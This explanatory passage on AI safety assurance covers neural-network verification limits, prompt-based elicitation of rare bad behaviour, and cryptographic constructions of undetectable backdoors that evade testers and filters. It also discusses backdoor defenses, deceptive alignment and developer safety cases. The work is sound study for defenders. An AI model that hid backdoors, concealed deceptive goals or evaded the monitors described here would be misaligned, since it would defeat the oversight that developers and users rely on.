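They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The team checked ten properties. One required that a network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took about five minutes per network, and one took about 50 hours. A few attempts ran out of time, and in others the team found inputs that violated the property.

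Randomized smoothing gives certificates for larger networks because it uses only their answers. In the standard version, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a program adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a picture, has the network classify many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The returned answer is then the same for every altered picture within a distance

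R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula holds because moving the picture by r moves the distribution of noisy copies by r. At worst, this lowers the first probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the second to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two values are equal when r = R.

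With σ = 0.5, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, R is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers changing every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture by about 0.3% of the range, but it doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of √3, or about 1.73. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same type.

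The program must also estimate p_A from samples, so its certificates hold only with a stated confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the largest radius it can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. Doubling that radius would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ copies. Versions for text delete or replace words at random, but they typically certify robustness to only a few changed words, which is little help against an attacker who writes a whole file.

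Methods that calculate bounds through the network have improved too. An annual verification competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though only for very small sets of altered pictures. But language models use a network design called the transformer, which *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), describes as "largely out of reach" of practical verification. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that researchers have done little work on verifying transformers. The bounds that Wadhwa and colleagues computed for language models are certain, but each covers only one prompt.

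### Why a proof may take too long to find

No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a simple property is NP-complete, which means that a fast method would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof builds logic out of neurons. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

NOT x = 1 − x and x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

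With such pieces, anyone can turn a logical formula into a network of similar size that allows a deletion exactly when the inputs make the formula true. Deciding whether any input makes the network allow a deletion is then as hard as deciding whether any input makes the formula true, the classic NP-complete problem.

Proving that a network is safe is harder than proving that it is unsafe. A single failing input proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network. But unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most experts doubt, for every proof system there are safe networks with no short proof of safety.

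Transformers can be even harder to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any text makes a given transformer answer "yes" is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. If "yes" means that the agent will destroy data, this is the worst-case question.

The proof starts from a puzzle: arrange square tiles in 2ᴺ columns so that all adjacent edges match. A text can list the tiles in order, each with its column number in binary. The transformer checks each tile against the previous tile and against the latest tile with the same column number, which is its neighbor in the row before. A small transformer can therefore check an enormous arrangement, and deciding whether any text passes means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. The shortest passing text can be at least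 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols long, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in n. For n = 10, that length is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

No product can read such a text. If the company cares only about texts up to some feasible length, a failing text is quick to check and the problem is back in NP. The result also concerns a simplified transformer whose attention steps each look at exactly one position. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) calls this model a stepping stone towards real ones, though it adds that real transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't count so high and may be easier to verify. The NP-completeness result is therefore the more relevant obstacle for the coding agent.

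### Nobody can write "not catastrophic" as a formula

The ACAS Xu properties were easy to state because they related five numbers to a choice among five pieces of advice. The coding agent's rule is harder to state formally because it forbids actions that the agent could have foreseen would permanently remove customer data without approval, and nobody knows how to write "could have foreseen" as a formula over text. The company could instead try to prove that the agent never issues a command to delete files outside its working folder, but the proof wouldn't cover a script that overwrites those files with zeros.

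In a comment on Christiano's 2018 essay, Shah suggested that this problem might rule out verification for alignment unless developers combined it with other methods. Christiano also found the problem more worrying than complexity, and suggested some partial remedies. A developer could train a slow, careful model of the overseer's judgment and use it as the specification for a faster model. The slow model need not run in the product, but any mistake in it becomes part of what the proof certifies. Or they could start with a narrow range of questions where a guarantee is feasible, and use each verified model to help build the overseer of the next.

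Christiano's last idea is to extend a checker for catastrophes to the imaginary situations that a proof has to consider, which avoids the need for a formula. For the two-neuron network, the checker would have to evaluate the state in which a and b both equal 1, even though no input produces it. He expected the resulting certificate to have a subtle statistical meaning. He didn't think any of the three remedies was sufficient alone.

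Shah also objected that verifiers usually rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas human judgment is slow and expensive. Christiano answered that if running the specification takes somewhat more resources than running the model, verification should take only somewhat more. This answer is reasonable if a trained model of the overseer supplies the judgments, but not if people have to.

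### A proof needs a model of the world

A proof about a network covers only the network's outputs. The ACAS Xu proofs would not have protected an aircraft with a faulty sensor. Similarly, the company might correctly prove that its agent deletes files only inside its working folder, but the agent could still destroy a hospital's records if the hospital had attached a live network drive inside that folder.

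To prove that no data will be lost, the company needs a mathematical description of the customer's machine, the network around it and the people who use it. For some failures, the description would also have to include facts that nobody knows yet. In Großmann's example, an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. The help looks harmless, but it could be dangerous if a new pathogen later turns out to depend on a closely related interaction.

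### A small probability that a prompt can raise

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behavior that training has made rare but not impossible. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem has four main assumptions:

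- The model's weights stay fixed while people use it.
- The weight α is greater than zero.
- Under every prompt, the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
- Text from P₋ is distinguishable from text from P₊. On average, each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β to the logarithm of the odds that the text came from P₋.

An attacker can then write a prompt in the style of P₋. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favor of P₋ by roughly e^β, until the model behaves almost entirely like its bad component. The number of sentences needed to bring the average score within d of γ, or below it, is

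(ln(1/α) + ln(1/d) + ln 4) / β.

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 5 and d is 0.1. By the formula, the attacker needs five sentences. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker still needs only seven. By a similar calculation, picking the best of 1,000 sampled answers adds just 1.4 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. A few sentences from a version trained to be disagreeable made the original model disagreeable too, and an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The disagreeable version was only a stand-in for the component P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model. β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the model before safety training, and the researchers conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

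The theorem depends on its assumptions more than the abstract suggests. It applies to a model that has learned a bad character and gives it a low weight. It doesn't apply to a coding agent that has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on every task, whatever it has read, because that agent has no persistent bad component and no prompt can raise its failure rate. The theorem also covers only the model, so an approval screen could still stop what the model tries to do. A strict limit on prompt length could help in theory, as Wolf and colleagues point out, but a coding agent has to read long files that strangers wrote.

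### The case that a worst-case guarantee is unattainable

In the most convincing version of this case, each way of obtaining a guarantee faces a separate obstacle. Großmann makes such an argument for AI systems in open-ended use. Verifying a finished model is computationally intractable in general. Testing can't replace verification, because a finite number of tests can't certify a model's behavior on an unbounded set of inputs. Training optimizes for examples, scores or written principles that only approximate what people want. Monitoring also has limits. Großmann cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which detectors of planted instructions performed near chance when the attack manipulated the context.

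Removing dangerous abilities may not work either, because useful work can depend on them. In one of Großmann's examples, a model builds a secure chat program and avoids a common encryption function because it has noticed a previously unknown flaw in it. Anyone who studies the workaround may learn where the flaw is, so a rule against revealing flaws would forbid the safe design.

These obstacles reinforce one another. Training leaves rare failures, verification is too slow to find them all, monitors miss some, and heavy use or a determined attacker eventually triggers those that remain, causing harm. As Großmann also points out, anyone who demands a guarantee for every situation can't dismiss the hard cases as unusual.

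Two other papers make stronger claims with weaker arguments. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One of its theorems, that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, is close to the result of Katz and colleagues. Another is that the safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have zero volume, so training will practically never find one. The two-neuron network is a counterexample. All seven of its weights and constants can change by up to 0.1 at once, and it still allows no deletion for any x from 0 to 1, so its safe settings have positive volume.

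Yao also claims that the coNP barrier applies to a failure rate of one in a billion, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero failure rate a system can have. That rate is about one in a trillion for a system that reads 40 random bits, and far lower for one that reads a page of text. Three billion random tests without a failure would support an upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate with 95% confidence, however complex the system is. Yao argues more convincingly that average-case analysis offers little comfort if a capable system is searching for its overseers' blind spots.

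Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavior, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Melo and colleagues had proposed avoiding this limit by building AI systems that are finite and always halt, so that a checker could in principle examine every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this works for one fixed system, though the check might take too long to be practical, but objects that a system that rewrites itself could become any of infinitely many others, and no algorithm can check them all in advance.

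But the company only has to check the one version of its agent that it sells, and it can examine the next before releasing it. Rice's theorem also allows a developer to choose a program that is easy to prove safe, as the two-neuron network shows. The argument is still a good reason not to let an AI system rewrite itself unchecked.

Neither Yao nor Gumbau Mezquita reported that their paper had passed peer review, and Yao wrote that a computer-checked version of the core proofs was still in progress. The transformer paper by Bergsträßer and colleagues appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

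### Easy properties and models built for verification

Christiano replies to the complexity argument that developers can choose both the property and the model. NP-completeness means that probably no method is fast for every network and every property, but a developer needs a proof for only one network and can train it to be easy to verify. The property can also be easy to verify if the model satisfies it with slack, meaning room to spare. In the two-neuron network, the true maximum was −2 and the limit was 0, so a bound that was 1 too high still proved safety. If the network's constant had been −1.5 instead of −3, its true maximum would have been −0.5, which is still safe, but interval bounds would have shown only that the score was at most 0.5, which doesn't prove safety.

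Shah suspected that worst-case guarantees would still need many orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the specification than training does, and that the ratio would grow in more complicated environments. Christiano doubted that this holds in general. He thought verification might add little computation if nearly any model is close to one that satisfies the property and the main task takes almost all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the extra computation was not inevitable.

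The results on image classifiers don't settle their disagreement. Smoothing made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, but a classifier that must label every picture has less freedom than the coding agent, which can refuse. A model that always refuses is trivial to certify, so the hard part is adding useful abilities while keeping the certificate. Nobody has done this with a large language model for a property as broad as the company's rule, though the complexity results don't rule it out.

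Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) propose training a model to reduce an estimated probability of catastrophe, which gives up certainty. They conjecture that for any network design and any precision, some method of analyzing a network's structure produces estimates at least as good as those from running the network on samples. This "matching sampling principle" is an average-case claim, where the average is over random networks of that design. A trained network is far from random, so the company would need a stronger version of the principle for its agent.

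### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

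The proof can be about an action the agent proposes instead of the neural network. Suppose the coding agent proposes to run a cleanup script. The company could require it to supply a proof that, in a model of the customer's file system, the script removes only temporary files. A short, ordinary program checks the proof and runs the script only if the proof is valid. The agent can be as large and as poorly understood as any current model, because the program rejects a false proof whatever its source. If the agent can't find a proof, it asks the account owner, so computational hardness makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous.

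Critics object mainly to the world model. Großmann considers it a strong assumption that the model will be accurate enough in open and changing environments. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that the physical world is too complex and our measurements of it too incomplete for strong guarantees about many of the threats that worry people most. The objection is much more serious for a system that designs medicines than for one that deletes files, because people wrote the file system and can read its code.

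Even there, errors in the world model can easily make the overall guarantee much weaker than the proof suggests. Suppose the company proves that the agent's scripts cause a permanent loss in at most 2.7 tasks in ten billion, but its model misdescribes the customer's machine in one task in a million. Any of the misdescribed tasks could end in a loss, so the company can defend a limit of only about one in a million, roughly 3,700 times its target. To lower that limit, it would have to examine customers' machines for attached drives and other things the model gets wrong, because a better proof about the same model wouldn't help.

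## Judging assurance when a flaw may be undetectable

An inspection can miss a serious flaw however careful it is, so a company that can't prove its agent safe can't always rely on inspection instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier hides a backdoor in the classifier, then charges applicants for advice on which few digits of an application to change so that the bank approves the loan.

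The company behind the coding agent could face the same problem if it bought a classifier to decide which deletions to allow. It would want to check the classifier for backdoors before using it.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a referee flips a coin and hands a tester either a clean classifier or a backdoored one. A tester who guesses is right half the time. The two kinds of classifier are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. Formally, for every efficient program A,

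|Pr[A accuses a backdoored model] − Pr[A accuses a clean model]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A tester with unlimited time could try every key, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

The two models still behave differently on inputs that carry the trigger. A backdoor is undetectable if efficient testers can't discover that such inputs exist. The definition has a black-box version, in which the tester can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which the tester also has the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that hiding a backdoor from a white-box tester is strictly harder, because that tester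 can also run any query a black-box tester can.

### Hiding a backdoor from queries

A supplier could have the classifier approve any deletion request that ends in a secret 256-bit password. Testers would practically never type the password by chance. But anyone could find it by reading the weights or copy it after seeing one attack.

A digital signature removes both weaknesses. The owner of a private signing key can compute a signature for any message. The signature is a string of bits that depends on the message. Anyone with the matching verification key can check it, but cryptographers know no efficient way to forge one, even for someone who has seen many genuine signatures.

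The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise it gives the clean classifier's answer. The two classifiers therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a program would have to forge a signature to find a difference. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a difference. This construction works for any model, however the supplier trained it.

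Testers can't produce a signature, just as they can't factor RSA-2048, but the supplier has the signing key and can turn almost any input into a trigger by changing a few hundred bits. For example, a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 color values. A 512-bit signature would fit into the last bit of 512 of them, changing each by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would see.

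A tester who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it. But the tester still couldn't trigger the backdoor, because the weights contain only the verification key. If the company rejected a classifier only after seeing an input on which it fails, it would accept this one.

More training might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can convert any network into one that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The new network contains three copies of the old one and outputs their majority vote. A small change to any single weight doesn't change the vote, so the slopes that gradient descent follows are all zero. Three identical copies would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the weights, so this trick mainly threatens a company that retrains a model without inspecting it.

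### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

For some models, having the weights doesn't help. Random Fourier features is a method for training a network with one hidden layer. It picks the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. The network's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and wᵢ are the trained weights.

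A dishonest supplier chooses a secret vector s and draws the random weights so that every gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + s) + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer flips unless the sum was almost exactly zero. The vector s can also be sparse. For example, if the input has 10,000 numbers, s could change just 100 of them.

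The weights look like ordinary random numbers to someone who doesn't know s. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that could tell the difference would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The supplier can use exactly the training method and data the client specified, because the attack changes only the random numbers. The researchers prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

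This backdoor has a weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. Anyone who obtains an attacked input and the original can subtract one from the other to get s, then use the backdoor or check other inputs for it.

### A fragile model that looks robust

Suppose that some training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, so that no small change to an input ever alters the answer. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in models from this method, a backdoored classifier can look identical to a robust one even though every input has an adversarial neighbor, meaning a nearby input that gets the wrong answer. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient test that approves the robust classifiers and rejects the backdoored ones.

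The signature construction applies to every training method, including future ones, when testers can only query the model. If testers also have the weights, the conclusion holds only for training methods with a white-box undetectable backdoor.

A valid certificate, such as the interval-bound proof for the two-neuron network, holds no matter who trained the model. But for the affected training methods, no efficient verifier given only the model and its training data can reliably certify the robust models without also approving fragile ones.

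### How far the theorems reach

These theorems are about a malicious trainer who plants the flaw and keeps the key. They depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Developers of language models train every layer, which might destroy a pattern planted in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a pattern could survive training.

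Later researchers have tried to widen the range. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that used cryptographic functions to build backdoors into transformer language models. No efficient attacker can trigger those backdoors without the key, even with access to the weights, but the construction doesn't fully hide that a backdoor exists. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies stronger concealment, meant to withstand even testers with unlimited computing power.

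*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to deep networks, provided that developers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. In the paper's procedure, the supplier converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest supplier adds the backdoor just before the obfuscation.

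The proof uses a generator that stretches a short secret seed into a longer number that looks random. The backdoor opens only if the generator stretches part of the input into the number stored in the circuit. Suppose seeds have 128 bits and stretched numbers have 256. If the stored number is truly random, the chance that some seed produces it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the backdoor almost certainly never opens and the circuit behaves like the clean one. The obfuscation then makes the two circuits indistinguishable. If the supplier instead stores a number made from a secret seed, the backdoor works, but no efficient tester can tell that number from a random one.

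Kalavasis and colleagues also outline a backdoor for language models that a pattern such as deliberate typos could trigger. They call their constructions purely theoretical. The kind of obfuscation they assume is still far too slow for practical use, and a client could refuse to buy an obfuscated model.

### Whether ordinary training could produce such a flaw

The company trains its own coding agent, so it also needs to know whether training could accidentally leave a flaw this hard to detect.

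These constructions are extremely unlikely to arise by accident. In the random-feature network, an honestly drawn gᵢ has about a 2% chance of landing within 0.01 of the required values for a given s, and the chance that 1,000 of them all do so is about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹. A signature checker is hardly more likely to arise, because it would do nothing on the training data, so gradient descent would not improve it. Nobody would hold the signing key, either. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proofs.

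They consider it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since reverse engineering neural networks is still a research problem. In a talk titled *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) gave deceptive alignment as the motivation for this work. A deceptive model's flaw would only have to evade the tests that the company knows how to run, not every efficient test.

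Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, warn against dismissing contrived constructions. They recall that programmers thought a weakness in smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, was a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The comparison is fair for a model from an untrusted supplier, but the thieves were looking for a weakness, and ordinary training involves no such adversary. Even in *Sleeper Agents*, researchers planted the triggers. The theorems are therefore a strong reason to distrust a dishonest supplier's model, but only weak evidence that accidental flaws will be undetectable.

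### Checking one input at a time

Christiano and colleagues reply to the impossibility results by giving the defender an easier job. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether the input it is about to process is a trigger. That would be enough for the coding agent if a monitor could stop a task before the agent acted on it. They define the problem as a game:

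1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f that gives yes-or-no answers.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

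Both functions must come from the same stated class, and the defender gets a full description of the function.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class returns "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that returns "yes" only on x* and an f* that returns "yes" only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated input, so it could only guess.

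For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of winning can approach 1 if and only if

ε = o(1/VC dimension),

meaning that ε shrinks faster than 1/VC dimension as the problem grows. Above that threshold, the attacker can hide among equally plausible functions. If a class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, the attacker can use just those inputs and flip one label, and the altered function looks as normal as the original.

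Below the threshold, the defender can use the model's outputs to predict what a clean model would output. The defender takes a random sample of inputs, learns from the model's outputs on them, and predicts the output for the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Most samples contain none of the inputs on which the backdoor changes the model's output, so if the vote disagrees with the model, the suspicious input is probably a trigger. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof limits the defender's error to about 1.5%.

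A large neural network is much harder to defend. Its VC dimension can exceed its number of parameters, so with a trillion parameters ε would have to be far below one in a trillion. A backdoor that changed the answer on 2.7 inputs in ten billion, the coding agent's target failure rate, would be well above that threshold, and in the worst case no defender could do better than a coin toss. The general method also takes exponential time.

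For defenders with limited time, Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size circuits, which are logic circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Obfuscation lets the attacker change a single answer in a way that no efficient defender can detect. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defense works for every network. A particular network may still be easy to defend, just as it may be easy to verify.

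"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" gives a very fast defense for decision trees when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the answer attached to the leaf where the questions end. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the clean tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The clean and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger. For this to happen so rarely, the depths of those paths must add up to at least 40, so at least one path must have a depth of 20 or more. In the clean tree, a random input goes that deep at most about 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore reject every input that reaches depth 20 and be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

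This defense examines how the model reached its answer, without having to learn the function. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar methods could spot the mechanism by which a deceptive model concludes that it is no longer in training. They also show how hard this could be with an example of two logical formulas, one of them backdoored, that disagree on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor that watched each gate separately for unusual signals would miss the trigger.

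ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the analogy limits what these results can show, because a deceptive model's trigger need not be random. Christiano and colleagues also distrust defenses that learn a replacement for the suspicious model, because a similar learning process might have produced the deception.

### Filters outside the model

A company could also leave the model unchanged and screen its prompts and outputs. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Ball and colleagues prove that for some language models, every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They prove a similar limit for output filters, even slower ones, when it is hard to judge whether an output is harmful. Both theorems depend on cryptographic assumptions.

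Ball and colleagues conclude that filters with only black-box access can't make a model safe, though they concede that the model in their proof may be contrived. A filter may still work well on a particular model. The theorems also don't apply to barriers that don't need to recognize harmful text, such as backups that the agent has no permission to change.

### What each kind of access can support

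| Access | What it can support | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | A bound on the failure rate for a stated mix of tasks | A trigger that testers can't produce |
| Weights | Discovery of crude backdoors, and proofs about networks that are simple enough | A backdoor concealed in random weights or by obfuscation |
| Training records | Evidence that the supplier used the agreed method and data | Tampering with the random numbers |
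| Control of the random seed, plus training records | Evidence that nobody planted a backdoor through the random numbers | Flaws that the agreed method and data produce by themselves |

Querying a model can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without revealing it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomized smoothing, which works if the noise added to the input is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. However, a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that still works despite the noise.

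*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors through queries alone when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. If the correct answer were a linear function of the input, for example, the company could choose a random r and compute f(x + r) − f(r) in place of f(x). Each query by itself would look random and would almost never contain the trigger. Nobody knows of a comparably simple pattern that determines which deletions a customer has authorized.

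Access to the weights is more useful if the company can reject designs that are hard to inspect. It could refuse obfuscated networks or require a classifier small enough for a verifier to check. Having a large network's weights doesn't by itself show that anyone has understood them.

Cryptographers have methods that let a supplier prove it trained a model by running an agreed program on agreed data. The client can check the proof with little computation, but producing it takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The client can supply them, or each side can commit to a random number before seeing the other's and then combine the two. The result is random if either side is honest. These methods work best when the supplier provides only computing power. If the client also relies on the supplier to choose the training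 method, the client has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

When the company has trained an agent itself, it already has the weights, records and seed, so the main remaining risks are accidental flaws, poisoned data or a dishonest employee. Christiano and colleagues hope that access to the whole training process could make hidden triggers easier to find. In their impossibility proof for circuits, the defender could easily detect the trigger if it had the key that the attacker used to build the function. Nobody has shown that the records of an ordinary training run contain anything as useful as that key.

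## Judging a developer's claim that a system is safe enough

Most people who have to judge an AI system must rely on a document from the developer claiming that the system is safe enough, and sometimes a report from an outside tester, because they don't have its weights or training records. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so the claim depends on a decision about how much risk to accept as well as on measurements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that a safety case also applies only to deployment in a given context.

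### Writing out the claim

A reader can examine a safety claim in four steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure, which situations the claim covers, what failure rate it tolerates and what evidence supports it. Leave a blank for anything the developer hasn't stated.
2. Check whether the evidence concerns the same failure, the same situations and the same version of the system as the claim.
3. Find the weakest of the four parts by asking how wrong each could plausibly be and how much the risk would grow as a result.
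4. Decide whether the claim would still justify using the system if that part were wrong.

Suppose the company behind the coding agent advertises "no data loss in ten million tests". By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper limit of three losses per ten million tasks. But if the company's checker only compares lists of files, it misses emptied remote databases. If the agent empties a remote database in one of every 10,000 tasks, the true failure rate is over 300 times the limit. Another 90 million tests would lower the limit tenfold without exposing the error, so the company should improve the checker first.

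### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing "very low alignment risk". Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

The rating has no number attached. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rated that model's alignment risk "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The same label therefore covers more than one level of risk, and a reader can't tell how far the risk could rise before the label changed. A rating can also apply to fewer situations than its label suggests. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the catastrophic risks of deployment low "given our current mitigations". That rating applies to the model with its safeguards,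 so it doesn't cover running the model without them.

These ratings are expert judgments about total risk. They combine how likely dangerous situations are with how the model would behave in them, so they are more like forecasts than guarantees.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out the kind of argument behind such a rating. Anthropic first argues from its experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training. It then reports that its alignment assessment found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misalignment that depended on context. Finally, it argues that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment, partly because the model is unreliable on complex tasks, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable.

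The weakest part of the safety claim for Opus 5 is the comparison with Fable 5. Any mistake in Fable 5's rating carries over, and small increases in risk can accumulate. If the tests could miss a 20% increase in risk from each model to the next, the tenth successor could be about six times as risky as the original, even though every comparison had found nothing new. A fresh assessment every few models would limit the buildup.

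### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats this ideal as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

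The standard requires a developer to argue and document that its system is safe enough. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI wants the documentation to cover how the developer grades the model in training, how it measures alignment, how it contains and monitors the model, and which senior leaders approve the run. The outline also includes worst-case stress tests, which search for failures but do not prove safety. Its weakest part is the tolerated failure rate, because it sets no limit on how often a model may escape or cause harm. The debate-based safety case for a research agent, by contrast, includes an explicit error rate.

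The guidelines also cover a narrow range of situations. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply to reinforcement learning but not to the use of the finished model, whether inside the company or by customers. Some of the proposals address known weaknesses in the evidence. OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' work where nobody can alter them, and blocking a run if the model recognizes tests more often than a set threshold.

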